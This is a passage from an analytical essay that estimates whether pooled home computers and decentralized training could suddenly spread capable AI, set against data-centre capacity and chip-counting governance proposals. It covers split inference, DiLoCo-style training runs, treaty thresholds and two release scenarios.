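Reading the weights on RTX 4090s adds only about 20 milliseconds, so the chain produces about two tokens per second. At that speed, generating the 25,000 tokens that Qwen3.8 27B needed for a single drawing would take more than three hours.

The chain could produce many more tokens in total by serving several requests at once, because each card is busy for only about a millisecond per token. If GLM 5.2 sends as much data per token as GPT-3, a 60-megabit-per-second upload would allow about 300 tokens per second across all requests. But if the same 17 computers each ran a smaller model at 50 tokens per second, they would produce 850 tokens per second in total. Pooling is worthwhile only when the larger model is much better, and Qwen3.8 27B scored almost as well as GLM 5.2 on the August index.

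Split inference makes the argument depend less on its first premise. A model too large for any single home computer can still run across several, though slowly and with fewer copies. The 72,000 computers in the central estimate would form about 4,200 chains of 17 computers each.

### Why training needs more communication

Training takes much more memory than running a model because the computer also stores a correction and some running averages for every weight. In a common set-up that Xue and colleagues describe, the total is 16 bytes per weight, compared with about half a byte to run a compressed model. A 24-gigabyte card could therefore train a model with at most 1.5 billion weights on its own, before counting intermediate results.

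The simplest way to share the work is to give every machine a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. After each batch of text, the machines average their corrections so that all the copies stay the same. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over home connections for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Its training used 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 batches. Sending and receiving 32 bits per weight after each batch would take

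2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about 8 days. For all the batches, that comes to about 5,000 years.

Averaging less often saves the most time. In DiLoCo, each machine trains by itself for up to 500 batches before the machines average their results. This divides the traffic by up to 500 and lowers quality only slightly when few machines take part, but quality falls further as more join. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the computing by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the computing needed by another 1.5, 10,000 machines would need about 6 times as much computing as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

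Developers can also compress the corrections. Rounding each one to 4 bits instead of 32 divides the traffic by 8, and sending only the largest ones reduces it further. Both methods lose information, though each machine can save what it left out and add it to a later message. DiLoCo and 4-bit rounding together would cut the 5,000 years to about 15 months.

Epoch AI considers the overall loss of quality modest. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024 with DiLoCo and 8-bit rounding. Epoch estimates that it is about as capable as a model from the same period that has 1.5 billion weights and took a similar amount of computing to train.

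None of this helps a computer that can't hold the model. To train a large model on home machines, developers also have to divide its layers among them, as in split inference. But training sends whole passages through the chain instead of single tokens, so the messages are much bigger. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Agora* that, for a model with 8.6 billion weights, every link has to carry 671 megabits for one passage of 4,096 tokens. That takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second.

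They reduced this about a hundredfold by designing the model so that about 50 numbers per token carry all the information that would otherwise take 5,120. The model they trained this way learned almost as well as a comparison model in a data centre. Both models used the same compression, so the small gap between them shows how much unreliable machines and connections impaired learning, but not how much the compression did.

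Larger models are easier to split between layers. Doubling the width of a model doubles the traffic at each link but quadruples the calculation each machine does between messages, so the machines spend less of their time waiting.

Phones are much harder to use. Xue and colleagues report that an app can typically use at most 512 megabytes of a phone's memory, so even a single layer may have to be divided among many phones. In their system, CLEAVE, a central server sends out small pieces of each calculation and collects the results, which are smaller than the inputs. This suits home connections, whose uploads are slower than their downloads.

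Phones and laptops also join and leave the network. If each has a 1% chance of dropping out in any hour, a group of 128 loses one about every 47 minutes, and a group of 1,024 loses one about every 6 minutes. CLEAVE recovered from dropouts at least 100 times faster than earlier systems, but only in simulations.

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, and its developers adjust the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. The attempts are ordinary inference, so separate copies of the model can make them. More than 800 machines took part in training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, and the ones making attempts used four times as much computing power as the ones adjusting the weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to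 do worse than the model it started from, though it says the training method may not be to blame.

### How large the runs have become

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in the largest data-centre runs had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

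The growth may stop before then, because somebody has to supply the machines. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. Epoch AI also compared decentralized training with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. AI hardware bought for the same amount could train a frontier model. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimated that the networks of 2025 could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but it did not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

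Two runs from 2026 show what kind of machines take part.

| Run | Weights | Total operations | Machines at one time | Gaming cards among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, with 112 H100s | None |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s expected in each | None |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 from contributors and 44 from the company | About 25 to 30 |

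*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three. Anybody could join without approval, but the project expected each participant to bring at least eight B200 data-centre chips. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging corrections, compressed more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. The project shows that ordinary internet connections are fast enough to train a model of this size, but it doesn't show that home computers are powerful enough.

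Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues trained, came closer to using home machines. Training took 40 days in May and June 2026, and 330 contributors' machines took part at some point. Of these machines, 55% had gaming cards and the rest had workstation or data-centre cards. Even the machines with gaming cards were unusual, because every machine needed at least 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200-megabit connection. The median machine had 504 gigabytes, which suggests many were servers.

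Pluralis's own data-centre machines ran the first and last groups of layers, which accounted for 30% of the total computing power, and helped with every group in between. If those machines were as fast as the others, the company supplied just under half of the computing power.

Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, training recovered within a few thousand steps. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have.

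But a new machine first had to spend 500 steps catching up with the others before it could contribute fully. At about 50 seconds per step, that is

500 × 50 = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.

A home computer that is free for 30% of the day, or about 7 hours, would spend almost all of that time catching up. This design suits computers left on for weeks and would gain almost nothing from those that are idle only overnight.

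Both runs are far below Epoch's trend. If that trend held, the largest decentralized run would reach about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, more than 20 times as many as Covenant-72B used.

### Rules that count chips

Some proposals for controlling AI depend on tracking chips. This works best if the chips are in a few large data centres, which are easy to find and belong to a small number of companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of dangerous new abilities while letting people keep using today's beneficial AI. Owners would have to register any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

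A related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a similar limit. The definitions in its *Article II* cover chips connected by a network as well as chips in one building. According to its *Article V Chip Consolidation*, intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. To find smaller ones, governments would use sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with technicians.

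A limit of 16 H100-equivalents severely restricts training. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their top speed do about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 would take 100 years.

The limit has much less effect on running a model that is already public. The same 16 chips together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for three copies of GLM 5.2. A model with 30 billion weights needs only one gaming card, which has less than half the computing power of an H100. Such rules could stop a company from training the model that would cause an overhang, but they would do little to limit copies on home computers once the weights were public.

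Kryś and colleagues argue that governments would still have some control at that point, because running a model at large scale takes specialised chips in data centres. This is true of the largest models but less so of models that fit on a gaming card, although even for those, data centres have far more capacity than homes.

Decentralized training could weaken control over training too. Kryś and colleagues worry that governments would find such runs harder to detect and shut down, since they would not depend on a single company or building. Volunteers might also create powerful open-weight models after companies had stopped releasing theirs. The researchers take no position on whether decentralized AI would be good or bad overall, and they list benefits such as less concentration of power and ways to learn from private data without collecting it in one place.

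The runs so far have been easier to stop than this suggests. No training network was fully decentralized when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and Pluralis-8B wasn't either. A central service run by Pluralis approved every machine that joined and had to keep renewing each machine's permission to take part. Only the company's own machines held the model's first and last layers.

Article VIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research on decentralized training and on training methods for consumer hardware. The concern is evidently that a limit on the size of clusters might not be enough if those methods improved.

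### Are dispersed machines too weak to matter?

Several researchers think worry about decentralized training is premature. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, says that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, add that only about a dozen companies own enough to train such a model, even if they spread the work over many sites. Kryś and colleagues point out that those companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralized projects make.

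The earlier estimates for home computers support this view. Those that can hold a 30-billion-weight model have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents between them. If they are available for 30% of the day and 2% of owners take part, that leaves

1,300,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 7,800 H100-equivalents.

The machines that trained Pluralis-8B ran at about 24% of their top speed. At that rate, 7,800 H100-equivalents could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, slightly less than it took to train GPT-4. Even this estimate is very generous, because it assumes that 72,000 home computers could work together as well as about a hundred machines did for Pluralis-8B, and it ignores the hours they would spend catching up.

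Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argues that paying people for the use of their machines could attract far more of them than relying on volunteers. Long, who works at Pluralis and so has an interest in the outcome, notes that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. But Bitcoin miners, like many Ethereum miners, bought their hardware specifically for mining, and Bitcoin mining chips can't train AI. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how much computing power payment could attract from computers that people already have at home.

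Reinforcement learning is the best reason to think that pooled home computers could matter more in future. If it becomes a larger part of training, more of the work will consist of separate attempts at problems, which home computers can make without waiting for each other. The model would still have to fit on one graphics card, and a data centre could make the same attempts faster.

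## When the spread of capable AI would be sudden

Home computers could be running about 72,000 copies of a new 30-billion-weight model within a few months of its release. On current figures, this would add very little to what data centres can do with the same model, whereas the argument's fifth premise is that it would add a lot. Home copies could still matter for other reasons.

### The combined estimate

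The estimate of 72,000 copies depends on three uncertain numbers. Between 6 and 29 million home computers can hold the model, each is available for 10% to 60% of the day, and 0.2% to 10% of owners might take part. The lowest values together give 1,200 copies and the highest give 1.7 million, but the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a fairer range is about 5,000 to 500,000 copies. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of owners who would take part.

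Data centres serve many users with each read of the weights, so one chip can run many copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post from 2024, assumes that an H100 generates about 2,000 tokens per second in total with a 70-billion-weight model. A model with 30 billion weights needs less than half as much calculation per token, so 4,000 is a reasonable guess. If each copy runs at 50 tokens per second, about the speed of a good home computer, one H100 runs

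4,000 / 50 = 80 copies.

About 33 million H100-equivalents are in use worldwide. Nobody would devote them all to one model, so the table counts 1% of them. The table also includes Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

| Hardware | Copies of a 30-billion-weight model at once |
|---|---|
| Home computers, central estimate | 72,000 |
| Home computers, likely range | 5,000 to 500,000 |
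| Every suitable home computer, whenever it is idle | 3.6 million |
| Colossus 1 | 24 million |
| 1% of the world's data-centre chips | 26 million |

About 900 H100s could do the work of all 72,000 home copies. A company could rent that many for $43,000 to $65,000 a day, at $2 to $3 an hour each.

The gap is narrower for agents, which work with long texts. A cache for 65,000 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes, so an H100 has room for about 25 copies instead of 80. Colossus 1 could run 7.5 million copies, still twice as many as all suitable home computers could run together.

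Phones are the only consumer machines numerous enough to reverse the comparison with data centres. Suppose a capable model took up 2 gigabytes, phone makers installed it by default, and two billion phones ran it while charging, for 30% of the day. On average, 600 million copies would be running at once, compared with about 200 million on 1% of the data-centre chips. But no model that small does frontier work, and two billion people would have to let others use their phones overnight.

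### Who uses the chips in data centres

Capable AI could spread suddenly through data centres only if their owners had chips to spare. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
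| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The total is 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation at the time, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so the five developers used between 38% and 51% of them. The rest probably ran weaker language models, open-weight models, image generators and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

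Few of these chips were idle. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a graphics chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be unlikely if many chips were idle. It also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor.

A chip already in use can be switched to a more valuable task, though contracts with customers would slow this down. Few people would have to agree to the switch, because a few companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Within a week, one of these companies could move more computing power to a new model than there is in all the home computers able to hold it.

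### Copies on the hardware that trained the model

The LessWrong post describes a hardware overhang that doesn't involve homes at all. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 graphics chips. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second and each copy needs 40, the cluster could run

24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies

as soon as training ended. The company would already have both the weights and the machines, so it wouldn't have to persuade anyone to install anything.

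The number is so large because a model is trained on an enormous amount of text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, while generating a token takes about two. The computation used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate 45 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size. One copy generating 40 tokens per second would take about 36,000 years to produce that many.

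The figure of 1.2 million is too high for frontier models, because Meta was still training a version of Llama 3 with 400 billion weights. That model needs almost six times as much computation per token, so the same cluster could run only about 210,000 copies of it.

Newer estimates allow a rough check of the LessWrong post's figure. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of memory production to calculate how many agents the next few years' chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that chips made with the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. If sales keep growing at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that You found, chips sold from 2025 through 2027 will total about 130 million H100-equivalents. Each H100-equivalent would then support about 0.25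 to 1.3 frontier agents, compared with 50 copies in the LessWrong post.

Much of the difference is because today's frontier models are larger and agents have to keep long texts in memory. On the newer figures, a training cluster the size of Colossus 1 could run 75,000 to 400,000 frontier agents, and all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 400,000 to 2.3 million. The post's estimate of a million copies is therefore still about right for a whole company but too high for one cluster.

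Other forecasts were higher. *Counting AGIs*, another LessWrong post, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6 to run in parallel. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million digital workers, but stressed that the systems could not yet do every task people do.

It is harder to say what a million copies could achieve together. The post predicts that they would form a "collective superintelligence", since every copy can understand the others' work and receive the same improvements. One commenter replied that combining many copies of GPT-4 had never produced anything like a much better model. Others pointed out that identical copies have the same blind spots, and that the world already has eight billion people.

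One commenter in the same discussion imagined millions of copies of a model sending the hardest examples they encountered to a central cluster of a few thousand chips, which would keep training the model. The copies would then download updates of only a few megabytes. The idea could apply to home computers, since a home connection could easily handle updates that small, but whoever ran the central cluster would control what the copies learned.

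### What a home copy adds to a service with a billion users

OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, so nearly everyone who owns a suitable gaming PC can already use a better model through a website. Running a model at home is mainly useful to people who can't or won't use a company's service.

Some users want privacy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a government can run the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 on classified computers with no outside connection. The government needs no contract with OpenAI and doesn't have to negotiate a usage policy. Households and criminals get the same independence when they download a model.

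Price is a weaker reason to run a model at home. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Home users gain from some of the same improvements, but by the earlier estimate they would save only 41 cents a day.

The most important difference is that nobody can switch off the home copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the release of weights irreversible because developers lose this control. They also warn that developers may discover some dangerous abilities only after a model is widely available. Developers can still restrict a hosted model at that point, but if people have downloaded it, they can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch.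 Even 5,000 copies, the low end of the estimate, could therefore do serious harm if the model were good enough at a task such as breaking into computers.

### A jump in ability that small machines can run

Capable AI would spread suddenly only if a new model could do something that earlier ones could not. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that progress will probably be gradual. He argues that before anyone builds a system that does a valuable job very well, somebody will have built one that does it slightly worse, because many people are trying and even the worse system is worth money.

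Recent progress mostly fits this view. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But those models came from a new method, and Greenblatt and Mallen, who study AI risk, cite the models as a precedent for a large algorithmic advance. They think such an advance could lead to a period of fast progress without a large increase in chip production.

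A model can also become useful for a new task abruptly, even while its test scores improve smoothly. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as how well it predicts the next word, from its capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves steadily, but a capability may appear quickly once performance passes some level. They add that most of these changes turn out to be gradual on closer inspection.

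A jump in efficiency on its own would reach data centres first. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a model of training costs in which greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets people with less money train a model of a given quality. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get a better model for the money they already spend. Large companies therefore reach each new ability first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals. By the time individuals reach it, the large companies have more capable models.

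Their model is about training, but the same reasoning applies to running AI systems. If a discovery lets a gaming card do what only a data centre could do before, the data centre can use the same discovery to run a more capable system. Leaders lose this advantage on tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger program adds almost nothing.

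Such ceilings let home computers catch up, but they also make the change less sudden. On a task with a ceiling, the leaders will probably have offered nearly the best possible service for some time before home computers can match it. A consumer overhang requires a method that needs little hardware from the start, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like algorithm. Otherwise, the usual lag of 6 to 12 months gives people time to get used to the ability.

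### Who has the weights, and how long each task takes

A small model spreads only if somebody releases or steals its weights. Developers have good reasons to release them, such as attracting users or, in OpenAI's case, promoting American technology abroad. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Pilz and colleagues think governments and rival companies could realistically steal weights.

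However, the more valuable a small model is, the more its owner gains by keeping it private. A company with a 16-gigabyte model that did a skilled person's job could sell the model's work from a data centre at very low cost. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023. A sudden release is therefore more likely to come from a university, a company trying to catch up, or someone who has stolen a model.

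Even with the weights in hand, an owner can't do much if each task takes a very long time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what would happen if AI improved mainly by thinking longer about each problem. He suggests a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. By this rule, a model that uses 100 times as much computing per task performs as if it had received 25 times as much pre-training. But the same chips can then run only 1% as many copies, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Ord also concludes that open or stolen weights would become less useful, since their holders would still have to pay for the computing each task uses.

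This would affect home computers more than data centres. At 81 tokens per second, an RTX 5090 takes 3.4 hours to write a million tokens, so a PC that is free for 7 hours a day can do two jobs of that length each day. A job of 100 million tokens would take the same PC about seven weeks.

Agents already use much more text than people do. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens come from text they are rereading. Caching that text takes up memory, which home computers lack.

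Ord also describes how the computation needed for reasoning could fall again. A developer can let a model reason at length, then train a new model to give the same answers directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by repeating this cycle. The program ran its neural network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the network then learned to predict what this search would choose. If this works for general reasoning, developers will run the long computations during training, and people who download the finished model will get the benefit with little computation. Both trends are visible today, since the best local model reasons at great length while frontier models have learned to solve hard problems with fewer tokens.

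### From installing a model to using its work

Developers now do much of the work of preparing models for home use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 models appeared in February 2026 with instructions and compressed versions for home computers. People who already run local models could switch to a new one in an evening, and a browser update could bring one to many other people.

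However, installing a model doesn't change how a hospital or a court works. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI's adoption lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

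Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had expert reviewers assess research papers written by frontier agents, and the reviewers clearly rejected the papers. A model that cannot do open-ended work needs people to direct it, which limits how many copies are useful at once.

This is a strong argument against a sudden jump in economic output, but it is weaker for uses that need nobody's approval. Programmers and people who write fraudulent emails can both start using a model immediately. Slow institutions may therefore delay many of a new model's benefits more than its misuse, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues want society to invest more in resilience.

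### Two scenarios

| Condition | A frontier ability reaches homes a year late | An efficient algorithm appears overnight |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in ability | No, people have used it online for a year | Yes |
| Low hardware needs from the start | No, the first version needed a data centre | Yes |
| Weights available | Yes | Only if somebody trains a model and releases it |
| Little inference per task | Perhaps | Unknown |
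| Easy installation | Yes | Yes, once somebody adapts the software |

Suppose a company offers a model that can find serious security flaws in ordinary business software. The company monitors how people use the model and bans those who attack others. A year later, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters can do the same work.

The total amount of such work hardly changes on the day of the release, because 72,000 home copies add less than 1% to what a small share of the world's chips could do. Data centres will have expanded during the year, perhaps as much as in the year to autumn 2026, when their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Li. The same work will also have become much cheaper online.

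From that day, the company can no longer ban anyone from using this ability, so safety depends on what defenders did during the year. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their better models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This could work well for software but would help less in biology, where the researchers think attackers may have a lasting advantage.

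In the second scenario, a research group publishes a new method and a 16-gigabyte model that can do everything a frontier agent can. On the earlier figures, the world's data centres could run 8 to 43 million frontier agents if they did nothing else. Each H100-equivalent could run about 25 copies of the new model, for a total of over 800 million, which is 20 to 100 times as many. Companies could load the model on many of their chips within days.

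Home computers would go from running no such agents to running tens of thousands. Enthusiasts might switch almost at once, as Ethereum miners did when their payments stopped. If the work were worth several dollars a day, half of all suitable owners might eventually join in, running 1.8 million copies. This would be a sudden spread of capable AI, but nearly all of it would take place in data centres.

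The result depends on what the group publishes. If it describes the method without releasing weights, somebody has to train a model before it can spread. If training required a data centre, the largest companies would finish first, and they would probably train something bigger and better than a home computer could hold. If a single gaming card were enough, as Byrnes thinks possible, thousands of groups could train their own models and no company would have much of a head start.

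Home computers would matter most if governments reacted by banning the new model from data centres. Five companies own most of the chips, so such a ban could take effect quickly. Most of the copies still running would then be in people's homes, and the authorities would have to find each machine to stop them.
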